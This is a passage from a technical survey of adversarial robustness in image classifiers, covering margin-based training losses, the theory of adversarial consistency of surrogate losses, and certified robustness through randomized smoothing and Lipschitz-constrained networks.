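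*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) reports that a later study of training settings also found smooth activations more robust than ReLU. The 9.3-point gain from smooth activations, with no loss of accuracy, is also much larger than the 1.6-point gain from a growing budget, although the datasets and networks differ. Of all the changes discussed here, smooth activations have the clearest evidence that they raise robustness. The evidence for growing budgets and noise is stronger for steadying training than for raising robustness.

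Xu and colleagues use the Swish activation in DyART's CIFAR-10 networks. Swish suits their method because the formula for the margin's gradient requires the logit margin to be differentiable at the boundary point. However, some of the difference in robustness between DyART and a defence that uses ReLU may come from the activation instead of the margin loss.

### When the loss is too flat around an image

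A robust network's loss should change little as the input moves, but a very flat loss can also prevent the attack from finding adversarial examples. This happened in MMA training when it used only misclassified images and boundary points.

Suppose two networks have the same margin on an image, but between the image and the boundary, the logit margin falls from 4 to zero in one network and from 0.2 to zero in the other. The loss at the boundary point is the same in both, so training only at that point does not reward the steeper slope.

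PGD in the ℓ∞ norm can follow a gentle slope because it uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate. Dividing all the logits by 20 leaves those signs unchanged, apart from rounding. But if the loss has an overall slope of 0.02 in some direction, local ripples with slopes of up to 0.05 can reverse the sign and make PGD step in the wrong direction. Ripples of that size can't reverse the sign when the overall slope is 0.4.

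Ding and colleagues measured how steeply the logit margin changes as an image is perturbed. They ran PGD at 8/255 on 50 training images and 50 test images and kept the perturbations that failed to change the prediction. They then computed the margin at nine evenly spaced points between each original image and its perturbed version. The curves were flatter for the network trained only on boundary points and mistakes than for one trained with ordinary PGD. After they added cross-entropy on the unaltered images to the loss, most of the curves became steeper.

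The added term acts most strongly where the loss is flattest. With two classes, the size of the term's slope with respect to the logit margin is 0.45 at a margin of 0.2, but only 0.018 at a margin of 4. The term therefore raises the logit margin at the image quickly at first, then has little further effect.

In the comparison at 8/255 described earlier, the term lowered robust accuracy by 3.5 percentage points under PGD attacks on the network itself, but raised it by 0.9 points when Ding and colleagues also included perturbations made for other networks. Testing only with PGD would have made the flatter network look more robust.

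## Does minimising a margin loss minimise adversarial error?

Adversarial error is one minus robust accuracy against a perfect attacker. Minimising a surrogate loss instead is safe only if doing so also minimises adversarial error. For the most popular losses, it sometimes does not, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

Most of the theory covers two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The network gives each input a score $f(x)$ and predicts the positive class when the score is positive. The signed score $t = y f(x)$ is the two-class logit margin. A loss $L(t)$ falls as $t$ rises, and its adversarial version is the largest loss over all perturbations within the budget.

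In this literature, the margin in the margin loss $L$ is a score, and distance enters only through ε. Adversarial cross-entropy has this form. The penalties in MMA training and DyART depend on the distance to the decision boundary, so the theorems below don't apply to them directly.

### Calibration and consistency

The surrogate risk is the average of a surrogate loss over the data distribution. A loss is consistent if, for every distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose surrogate risk approaches its lowest possible value also has an error that approaches its lowest possible value. Both lowest values are taken over essentially all functions from inputs to scores, not just those a network can represent.

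Calibration is the same requirement at a single input, whose label is positive with probability η. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) explains that a consistent loss is always calibrated. In ordinary classification, the reverse also holds for continuous losses of this kind, because the best score can be chosen separately at each input. This is no longer possible with an attacker, because the score at one input affects the loss at every input within ε of it.

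Without an attacker, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses all meet this condition. Meunier and colleagues proved that no convex loss is calibrated or consistent when there is an attacker.

### Labels that are a coin flip

*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a short counterexample that also works in one dimension. Inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, each label is equally likely to be either class, and the attacker can move an input by up to 1. No classifier can have an error below one half, and a constant classifier achieves one half because no perturbation changes its prediction.

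Suppose a classifier scores $1/n$ at $x = 0$ and $-1/n$ everywhere else. The attacker can reach both a positive and a negative score from any input, so it can fool the classifier on every example, and the error is 1. But the worst signed score is only $-1/n$, so the surrogate risk is $L(-1/n)$, which approaches $L(0)$ as $n$ grows.

For a convex loss, $L(0)$ is the lowest possible risk. Even without an attacker, a score of $t$ on a coin-flip label has an average loss of

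$$\tfrac12\big[L(t) + L(-t)\big] \;\ge\; L(0),$$

by convexity. The surrogate risk therefore approaches its minimum while the error stays at 1. The table gives the risks for three classifiers, including those under the ρ-margin loss, which the next subsection defines.

| Classifier | Adversarial error | Hinge | Logistic | ρ-margin, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1 everywhere | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.813 | 0.500 |
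| Score 0.01 everywhere | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.995 |
| Score 0.01 at zero, −0.01 elsewhere | 1 | 1.01 | 0.698 | 1.000 |

The last classifier has a lower logistic loss than the first, although its error is twice as high. The isolated point at zero isn't essential either, because the linear score $x/100$ also has a hinge risk of 1.01 and an error of 1.

A classifier that scores exactly zero everywhere minimises the logistic risk. It is harmless because, if a score of zero counts as positive, it is a constant classifier with an error of one half. Problems arise with classifiers whose scores are arbitrarily close to zero but change sign within the attacker's reach.

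Dropping convexity is not enough to solve this. Meunier and colleagues show that the ordinary sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^t)$, which is not convex, also fails. For this loss, the sum $L(t) + L(-t)$ is 1 at every score, so it penalises scores near zero no more than any others.

### Why the ρ-margin loss escapes

The ρ-margin loss is

$$L_\rho(t) = \min\big\{1,\; \max\{0,\; 1 - t/\rho\}\big\}.$$

The loss $L_\rho$ is zero once the signed score reaches the target ρ, as with a hinge, but it is also capped at 1 for misclassified examples. Suppose an example's two labels are equally likely. With a hinge, moving the score away from zero lowers the loss for one label and raises it at least as much for the other. With the cap, the loss for the other label stays at 1, so the sum $L_\rho(t) + L_\rho(-t)$ falls from 2 at $t = 0$ to 1 once $|t|$ reaches ρ. The best choice is therefore to favour one class with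 a score of magnitude at least ρ.

Frank and Niles-Weed proved that this is the whole story for continuous, non-increasing losses that approach zero at large scores. Such a loss is adversarially consistent if and only if

$$\min_t \tfrac12\big[L(t) + L(-t)\big] < L(0),$$

where the minimum may be a limit at infinite scores. When the condition holds, scores near zero are clearly suboptimal whatever the label probability, so a sequence of improving classifiers can't hover there. The sigmoid passes once it is shifted to the right, to $1/(1+e^{t-\tau})$ with τ > 0. Meunier and colleagues had proved that this shifted loss is calibrated and conjectured that it is consistent.

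The ρ-margin loss also gives a bound for classifiers that have not reached the minimum risk. Their excess adversarial error, the amount above the lowest possible error, is at most their excess surrogate risk. A classifier whose ρ-margin risk is within 0.02 of the lowest possible is therefore within two percentage points of the lowest possible adversarial error. The bound holds because the loss is never below the error it replaces and the two have the same lowest possible value.

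However, this loss is hard to optimise. Its slope is −1/ρ between zero and ρ and zero everywhere else, so examples that the attacker already fools, which are nearly all of them early in training, contribute no gradient. The loss is also non-convex, so gradient descent can stall where it is flat. A smaller ρ brings the loss closer to a count of errors but narrows the range of scores with a nonzero gradient.

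The shifted sigmoid is never flat, but its slope is small on badly misclassified examples. With τ = 1, the slope at a signed score of −5 is about 1% of its maximum.

### The same argument with distances

The coin-flip data can also test a penalty on the distance itself, which the published theorems don't cover. The signed hinge of Elsayed and colleagues penalises an example by $\gamma - R$ when $R$, its signed distance to the boundary, is below the target $\gamma$. $R$ is negative for a misclassified example. For a coin-flip label, the average penalty is $\gamma$ when the boundary lies within $\gamma$ of the input, and higher when it lies farther away.

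When the target is 2, twice the attack budget, a classifier with its boundary at $x = 0$ reaches the lowest possible average penalty, even though every input is within the attacker's reach of that boundary. A constant classifier has half the adversarial error but an infinite penalty, because the boundary is infinitely far from its mistakes. Measuring distances instead of scores therefore doesn't fix the problem with convexity.

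DyART's margin term behaves differently because it ignores misclassified examples. With the hinge slope (α = 0) and exact distances, it has the same gradient as the ρ-margin loss applied to distance, with γ in place of ρ. That loss can be rewritten, apart from a factor of γ, as

$$\gamma - \min\{\gamma, \max\{0, R\}\} = \int_0^{\gamma} \mathbf{1}[R \le r]\, dr,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[R \le r]$ is 1 if an attack with budget $r$ succeeds and 0 otherwise. Averaged over the data, this is γ times the average adversarial error across all budgets from zero to the target. Minimising it exactly would therefore minimise that average.

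This goal is sensible, but it differs from minimising error at one chosen budget. The PGD and MMA networks in the first section had nearly the same area under their accuracy curves but very different accuracy at individual budgets. DyART's full objective also includes cross-entropy, and its search only approximates the distances.

### Which classifiers can training choose from?

The first disagreement in this literature was over whether calibration is enough for consistency. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) studied linear classifiers and concluded that the calibrated losses they proposed were also consistent. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) accepted the calibration results, apart from small differences in definitions, but showed that they do not imply consistency.

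Their own analysis restricts the choice of classifier to a class such as linear models or one-layer ReLU networks. This is closer to real training, which can't choose an arbitrary function. A loss is consistent for a class if bringing the surrogate risk close to its minimum within the class also brings the adversarial error close to its minimum there. Convex losses are not calibrated for these classes either. For linear models, no continuous loss is consistent for every distribution.

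The last result is compatible with the positive one for the ρ-margin loss because the two differ in which classifiers are available. Suppose a class contains only two classifiers. Under attack, classifier A is wrong on 10% of examples and has a signed score of 0.1 on the rest, while classifier B is wrong on 30% and has a signed score of at least 1 on the rest. With ρ = 1, A has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 and B has a risk of 0.30, so minimising the loss selects B, which has three times the error of A.

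The linear models in this analysis have weight vectors of length 1, so A's scores cannot be rescaled. If any function were allowed, multiplying those scores by ten would lower A's risk to 0.10. A smaller ρ would fix this example, but the same problem would then occur with other data.

Awasthi and colleagues also showed in 2021 that the ρ-margin loss is consistent for linear models and some ReLU-based ones if the class contains a classifier that attains the lowest surrogate loss and some further conditions hold. A version of the loss that takes the worst case over perturbations is consistent for one-layer networks under similar conditions. In their simulations, many calibrated losses were not consistent, which agrees with their correction of the earlier claim.

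Meunier and colleagues object to a definition in both earlier papers that counts a score of exactly zero as wrong for both labels. If there is no attacker and only a single input, whose two labels are equally likely, every convex loss is lowest at a score of zero. The definition gives that score an error of 1 instead of one half, so ordinary logistic regression would count as inconsistent, contrary to the standard theory. Meunier and colleagues avoid this by assigning zero to the positive class. The adversarial counterexample still holds under their definition because its scores are never exactly zero.

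### When convex losses are consistent after all

The coin-flip example is extreme because its classes are identical and the attacker can reach the middle of the data from anywhere. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) examines which distributions cause convex losses to fail. The answer depends on the adversarial Bayes classifiers, which are the classifiers with the lowest possible adversarial error.

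If the data distribution has a density, a convex loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense is also adversarially consistent for that distribution exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is "unique up to degeneracy". This means that if two classifiers are optimal, any classifier that agrees with them wherever they agree with each other is optimal too. The condition fails for coin-flip data, where both labels are equally likely at every input. Always predicting positive and always predicting negative are both optimal, but predicting positive on half of the inputs and negative on the other half gives a higher adversarial error.

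Equivalently, minimising a convex loss minimises adversarial error if some optimal attack leaves the data with essentially no inputs at which both labels are equally likely.

If two equally common classes follow bell curves of equal width, centred at −1 and +1, the best attack with budget ε shifts each curve towards the other by ε. At a budget of 0.5, the centres move to −0.5 and +0.5, and the labels are equally likely only at zero, so convex losses are consistent. At a budget of 1, the curves coincide and the labels are equally likely everywhere. Convex losses are not consistent at this budget or any larger one. If the curves instead have the same centre but different widths, convex losses are consistent at every budget.

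Minimising a convex loss is also enough to minimise adversarial error when some classifier has zero adversarial error, as Meunier and colleagues proved. This happens when the classes lie more than 2ε apart. What happens in general between these cases is unclear. Frank cites a distribution for which uniqueness fails at every positive budget, even though the best ordinary classifier is unique. Methods for checking uniqueness work mainly in one dimension, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

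### How quickly does the error fall?

Consistency does not say how small the surrogate risk must be before the error is small. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, derives such rates for the losses that adversarial training commonly uses. Suppose that after an optimal attack on the surrogate risk, the probability of a positive label is at least α away from one half at every input. The excess adversarial error is then at most

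$$\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{L(0) - C(\tfrac12 - \alpha)}$$

times the excess surrogate risk. Here $C(\eta)$ is the lowest average loss at an input whose label is positive with probability η.

For labels at least as lopsided as 75:25, this factor is 5.2 for the hinge and 20 for the logistic loss. If the labels can be as balanced as 55:45, it rises to 26 for the hinge and about 520 for the logistic loss. An excess logistic risk of 0.001 then guarantees only that the error is within 52 percentage points of the best. These factors may be larger than necessary, because for the ρ-margin loss the same formula with α = 0 gives 5.2, while the direct proof gives 1.

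The difference between the hinge and the logistic loss comes partly from smoothness. As α shrinks, the denominator falls like 2α for the hinge but like 2α² for the logistic loss, because the logistic loss is curved around zero and so barely distinguishes a nearly balanced label from an evenly balanced one. Frank describes a similar pattern in ordinary classification, where consistent piecewise-linear losses give error bounds proportional to the excess risk, while convex losses that are strictly curved, at least locally, can do no better than a square-root rate. At that rate, an excess risk of 0.0001 may still allow an excess error on the order of 0.01.

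A smooth loss can therefore be easier to optimise but need a much lower excess risk for the same guarantee. Frank notes a related trade-off in ordinary classification, where convex losses that can be learned from fewer examples typically have weaker error bounds.

A more general bound applies even when label probabilities under attack come arbitrarily close to 50/50, provided that the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique in the sense above. This bound weakens as more of the attacked data gets close to 50/50. Frank leaves open whether any of these bounds are the best possible and how many training examples they would require.

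### Losses designed from the theory

Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Adversarial Robustness*, used this theory to design losses for multi-class training. They start from a loss $L$ whose slope never exceeds ν in size. If an attack lowers the signed score from $t$ to $t_{\text{worst}}$, then

$$L(t_{\text{worst}}) \le L(t) + \nu\,(t - t_{\text{worst}}).$$

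They call the right-hand side a smooth adversarial loss, where "smooth" means flat around an input. It combines the ordinary loss on the unaltered input with a penalty on how far the score can fall.

With more classes, the method sums $L$ over the differences between the true class's logit and that of each other class. The penalty is ν times the largest change, measured in the ℓ2 norm, that an attack can cause in the vector of these differences. Ten-step PGD approximates this change. The algorithm is called PSAL, for principled smooth adversarial loss.

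Awasthi and colleagues compared it with TRADES, a popular method that adds a penalty to cross-entropy for how much the predicted probabilities change under attack. They used TRADES settings that Gowal and colleagues (2020) had tuned, and the same network architectures for both methods. The table shows average accuracy in percent over three runs, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

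| Data and network | Method | No attack | 40-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 84.33 | 55.92 | 55.19 |
| | PSAL | 86.07 | 57.12 | 55.66 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | TRADES | 85.34 | 57.90 | 57.05 |
| | PSAL | 86.63 | 59.01 | 57.46 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | TRADES | 60.56 | 31.39 | 29.93 |
| | PSAL | 62.25 | 34.11 | 30.63 |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | TRADES | 93.03 | 61.01 | 57.84 |
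| | PSAL | 94.31 | 63.12 | 58.08 |

PSAL is better in every comparison. It improves ordinary accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 points, which is well outside the variation between runs, but improves accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.2 to 0.7 points. Its gain under PGD is more than twice its gain under AutoAttack in every row, so much of the advantage under PGD disappears under stronger attacks.

These results provide little evidence about consistency, because the experiments did not use the losses with the strongest guarantee. The theorem covers bounded losses such as the ρ-margin loss. For training, Awasthi and colleagues replaced these with convex upper bounds, using a logistic loss on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and an exponential loss on CIFAR-100. Their guarantee for the replacement compares the replacement's risk with the lowest risk of the bounded loss, and the difference need not shrink to zero.

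On coin-flip data, for example, the lowest PSAL risk with their logistic loss is 1, while the lowest ρ-margin risk is 0.5. The guarantee is then only that the error is within 0.5 of the best, which is true of every classifier. The classifier that changes sign at zero also approaches the lowest PSAL risk, so PSAL fails on the original counterexample.

The experiments also depart from the theory by squaring the penalty. Awasthi and colleagues argue that the two versions are interchangeable when the loss is convex in the classifier, but their argument allows ν to change. With two classes and ν = 1, suppose an attack lowers a signed score from 0.3 to zero or just below it. The original loss is about 1.10, which is above the error of 1, but squaring the penalty reduces the loss to about 0.89, so it no longer bounds the error.

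Awasthi and colleagues also prove that TRADES can fail on linear models even when a perfectly robust linear model exists, while a smooth adversarial loss built on the ρ-margin loss succeeds. Their example again fixes the length of the weight vector at 1. Deep networks can usually rescale their logits, so the example is weak evidence about how TRADES behaves on images.

### Finite networks and finite data

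If an attack succeeds on an example, the example's worst signed score is at most zero, so its adversarial loss is at least $L(0)$. Adversarial error is therefore at most the average adversarial loss divided by $L(0)$. This bound holds for any network and any set of examples, so this part of the theory applies to real training almost unchanged.

Cross-entropy also bounds adversarial error when there are many classes. A misclassified image has a true-class probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least log 2, about 0.69. An average adversarial cross-entropy of 0.10 therefore guarantees an adversarial error of at most 14.4% on the same images. This guarantee requires the true worst-case loss, which PGD can underestimate.

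Awasthi and colleagues suggest that the inconsistency of convex losses may explain the large gap between ordinary and robust accuracy, but their own observations about real data make this doubtful. They report that it is not hard to reach 100% adversarial accuracy by training on the training and test images together. Such a network can also push its adversarial cross-entropy on those images towards zero by scaling up its logits, and the inequality above then forces the error on them to zero too.

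For those images, at least, the obstacle is generalisation, not convexity. A network trained only on the training images is much less robust on the test images. Consistency does not account for that gap, because it assumes that training minimises the risk over the whole distribution.

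## What changes when the margin is guaranteed rather than estimated?

A certified radius is a distance within which a proof rules out any change of prediction, so it never exceeds the true margin, whereas an attack can only overstate the margin. Certified accuracy at ε, the share of test examples that a classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least ε, is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy.

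Training on the radius requires a bound that takes little computation and has a useful gradient. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant as the current best approaches against ℓ2 attacks.

### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any network into a new classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy, and predicts the class with the most votes. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy lands in the winning class, and $p_B$ the probability for the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that the vote has the same winner everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

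$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right].$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction $p$ of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5, $p_A = 0.90$ and $p_B = 0.05$, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64), or 0.73.

Many papers replace $p_B$ with its largest possible value, $1 - p_A$, which simplifies the formula to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ and reduces the radius to 0.64. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the simplified formula certifies nothing when $p_A$ is one half or less, although the full formula still can. For example, when $p_A = 0.45$ and $p_B = 0.20$, the full formula gives a radius of 0.18.

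The formula is easiest to check on a linear classifier. The example from the first section lies 2.4 from the boundary, so a copy with noise of σ = 1 stays on the correct side with probability $\Phi(2.4)$, or 0.992. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to this probability gives exactly 2.4. A flat boundary is the worst case for a given $p_A$, so the formula is also a lower bound for a deep network.

The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network inside it. It also depends on sampling, because nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly. The standard procedure uses 100,000 copies and a lower confidence bound that has a 0.1% chance of being too high. With these settings, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

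More noise raises the certified radius's cap of 3.8σ but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that when a class occupies a narrow or bounded region, the certified radius first grows with σ and then falls to zero. Practitioners therefore have to choose one σ for all images, much as they choose a fixed perturbation budget in adversarial training.

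### MACER puts a hinge on the radius

Cohen and colleagues trained the inner network with cross-entropy on noisy images, which does not directly reward a large radius. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, added a hinge penalty on the radius itself. With γ for the target distance, the loss on a correctly classified image is

$$-\log \hat p_y + \lambda \max\{0,\; \gamma - R\},$$

where $\hat p_y$ is the true class's average probability over the noisy copies.

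Votes don't give a useful gradient for R, because a small change to the weights usually changes no votes, so the estimated radius is flat almost everywhere. MACER instead averages the class probabilities, after multiplying the logits by 16 so that most probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Zhai and colleagues prove that the radius formula also holds for a classifier that predicts from the true averages.

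MACER only estimates this radius during training, using 16 noisy copies of each image on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet. If the model classified all 16 copies correctly at σ = 0.25, the usual confidence bound would certify a radius of about 0.10, while the radius used in the training loss could be near 1. The guarantee comes only after training, from the certification procedure with 100,000 copies.

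Here the cut-off also limits how much gradients are scaled up, because the hinge drops an image once it reaches the target. The slope of $\Phi^{-1}$ is 2.5 at a probability of 0.5, about 37 at 0.99 and about 300 at 0.999, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. Maximising the radius directly, without a cut-off, would therefore multiply some gradients by very large numbers when almost all the copies agree.

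The published target is 4σ. With a single rival class, an image reaches it at an average probability of 0.99997, where the slope is large but finite, about 7,500. In exact arithmetic, most of the growth in slope cancels because a probability near 1 barely responds to the logits. The cut-off probably helps mainly by removing images before their average probability rounds to exactly 1. It exempts few images otherwise, since 4σ exceeds the largest radius that the standard procedure can certify.

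Zhai and colleagues split certified error into images the classifier gets wrong and images it gets right with too small a radius. Cross-entropy addresses the first part and the hinge the second, so misclassified images get only the cross-entropy term. DyART uses the same rule and has the same drop at the boundary. At σ = 0.25 and the published λ of 12, an image that crosses into the wrong class has its margin penalty fall from 12 to zero and loses all its weight in the margin term.

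The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. SmoothAdv, by Salman and colleagues (2019), trains the smoothed classifier on adversarial examples.

| Noise | Training | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | Noise only | 75 | 60 | 43 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| | SmoothAdv | 74 | 67 | 57 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| | MACER | 81 | 71 | 59 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | Noise only | 65 | 54 | 41 | 32 | 23 | 9 |
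| | SmoothAdv | 50 | 46 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 29 |
| | MACER | 66 | 60 | 53 | 46 | 38 | 19 |

MACER certifies more images than SmoothAdv at small radii but fewer at large ones. At σ = 0.25, MACER took 61.6 hours to train on one graphics card, compared with 82.9 for SmoothAdv and 1.3 for training with noise alone. On ImageNet, with four cards, MACER took 118 hours and SmoothAdv took 193.

Zhai and colleagues also compared methods by average certified radius, with MACER scoring 0.726 and SmoothAdv 0.709 at σ = 0.5. Later methods scored higher. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) lists 0.76 for CAT-RS, but argues that comparing methods this way is misguided. Raising an image's $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much to the average as raising another image's from 0 to 0.76. With two balanced classes, σ = 1 and 200 noisy copies, a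 classifier that always gives the same answer scores 0.913, while one that gets 90% of the noisy copies of every image right scores 0.909.

Sun and colleagues set a new record for average certified radius on CIFAR-10, partly by discarding hard images during training. They conclude that methods tuned to this average sacrifice hard images for easy ones. SmoothAdv fits that description at σ = 0.5, where its accuracy at radius 0 is 15 points lower than that of training with noise alone. MACER's published figures do not show the same sacrifice.

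### Networks with a limited slope

A network is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance $t$ never moves its output by more than $Lt$. For two classes and a single score $f(x)$, the prediction can't change within $|f(x)|/L$. With more classes and ℓ2 distances, the certified radius is

$$\frac{\phi(x)}{\sqrt2\,L},$$

where φ is the logit margin. The factor √2 appears because the attacker can lower one logit while raising another. If L = 1 and the top two logits are 2.0 and 1.2, the radius is 0.57. As *Lipschitz Thinking* explains, the certificate takes a single forward pass.

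Any ordinary network has a Lipschitz constant, but finding it exactly is NP-hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound that can be very loose. Suppose one layer multiplies two features by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together they leave the features unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the two layers' constants is 100 and the certified radius is a hundred times too small. Designers avoid this by using orthogonal layers, which preserve lengths.

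Fixing L also prevents training from enlarging the logit margin by scaling up the logits, a problem described in earlier sections. A penalty on the logit margin therefore becomes a penalty on a guaranteed distance, and training does not need to search for the boundary or use a special gradient formula.

### Setting the target through the loss

Once the logits can't grow, cross-entropy gives nearly every image the same weight. In a two-class network with L = 1, an image on the boundary has only 1.3 times the weight of one with a certified radius of 0.5. Training therefore maximises the average score and puts little extra weight on misclassified images.

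The standard remedy is to multiply the scores by a constant τ, called the temperature, inside the loss. With τ = 20, the image on the boundary has about 11,000 times the weight of the other image. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) blame the default τ = 1 for part of these networks' reputation for low accuracy. With τ or the hinge target tuned, their small convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

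An offset does the other half of the job. Let $t$ be the signed score and $m$ the target, and subtract $m$ from the score before applying cross-entropy:

$$\frac1\tau \log\!\big(1 + e^{\tau(m - t)}\big).$$

As τ grows, this loss approaches the hinge, $\max\{0, m - t\}$, and it never differs from the hinge by more than $\log 2/\tau$. The offset sets where the penalty fades, and τ sets how abruptly. Well beyond the target, the loss decays almost exponentially with the certified distance, and τ plays the role of α in DyART. With more than two classes, training can raise every rival logit before computing cross-entropy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes EMMA this way, with adjustments that change during training.

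A target that is too high can now change which classifier has the lowest loss. In an invented dataset on a line, 30% of examples are positive at 0, 10% negative at 1, 20% positive at 2 and 40% negative at 3. A zigzag function with slopes of ±1 can score +0.5 on every positive and −0.5 on every negative. It makes no mistakes, and its hinge loss is zero at a target of 0.5. The straight line $2.5 - x$ misclassifies the examples at 1. But at a target of 3, the straight line has a hinge loss of 2.1 and the zigzag 2.5, so minimizing the loss favors the straight line despite its errors.

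When the target is this high, no example reaches the cut-off, so minimising the hinge loss just maximises the average signed score. For two balanced classes, this is equivalent to computing the Wasserstein distance between them, which is the least average distance one class must be moved to turn it into the other. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can have an error close to one half even when the classes don't overlap.

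Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, combine the two objectives. In the notation that Béthune and colleagues use, their loss is

$$-t + \alpha \max\{0,\; m - t\}.$$

An example whose margin is below the target has a weight of α + 1. Above the target, its weight is 1 rather than zero, so training keeps increasing the margins of safe examples. The α here balances the two terms and is unrelated to the exponential penalty.

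Serrurier and colleagues tested this loss on detecting eyeglasses in photographs of faces. Under their strongest attack, it kept 88.6% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2, compared with 80.8% for the hinge alone. At a budget of 5, the figures were 56.4% and 29.5%. Only 38% of the people wore glasses, so always answering "no glasses" would score about 62% at any budget, which is higher than both results at 5. These accuracies were measured under attack and are not guaranteed, and Serrurier and colleagues say that the constant they use for convolutions is not a strict bound.

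Béthune and colleagues tuned the hinge, the combined loss and cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and found that adjusting each loss's settings could trade accuracy for robustness. Choosing those settings seems to matter at least as much as choosing among the three losses.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what limits these networks. Béthune and colleagues prove that a Lipschitz constraint doesn't restrict the shape of the decision boundary, and they trained such a network to 99.96% accuracy on randomly labelled CIFAR-100 images. Lai and colleagues argue that the networks have limited capacity and can't achieve a low margin loss on all the data. Both can be right, because limiting the slope restricts how large the scores can be near a boundary but not where the boundary runs. Lai and colleagues propose a loss designed to enlarge the margins of most images instead of concentrating on a few. They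 also criticise an earlier loss that subtracts a multiple of the logit margin from cross-entropy, because its gradient is discontinuous and the margin term can dominate.

### How much the guarantee costs

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the strongest recent results for Lipschitz networks. The table gives certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 radii. Prach and Lampert (2022) introduced the AOL design in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, and BRONet is the network of Lai and colleagues.

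| Network | Parameters | No attack | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | 83M | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, generated training images added | 512M | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

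LipNeXt uses the EMMA loss and follows LiResNet's training recipe, so its gains over LiResNet come mainly from the architecture. Without extra data, the larger LipNeXt has higher ordinary accuracy but certifies fewer images at a radius of 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to robust overfitting.

Their ImageNet results show how much accuracy can fall when the target radius is larger. They trained two networks with two billion parameters each, setting the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. The network for a test radius of 36/255 has 57.0% ordinary accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy, while the one for a radius of 1 has 41.0% and 22.4%. Ordinary accuracy is 16 points lower at the larger radius, though other settings may differ too.

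Smoothing still certifies more images at large radii. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, MACER certified 43% of images in 2020, nearly twice LipNeXt's figure. On CIFAR-10 it certified 59% at a radius of 0.5, more than any network in the table above does at the smaller radius of 108/255 (0.42). But smoothing needs up to 100,000 forward passes per image instead of one, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

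Both approaches give up much more against the ℓ∞ attacks used in most adversarial training research. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 certificate must reach 1.74 to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The largest certified ℓ2 radius in the table, 108/255, covers ℓ∞ changes only up to just under 2/255. MACER with σ = 1 certifies 22% of test images at a radius of 1.75, but its accuracy without an attack is only 45%. DyART, which trains for ℓ∞ attacks, kept about 55% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 86% without an attack, but there is no proof that a better attack wouldn't lower the 55%.

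## How robust are the trained networks under strong attack?

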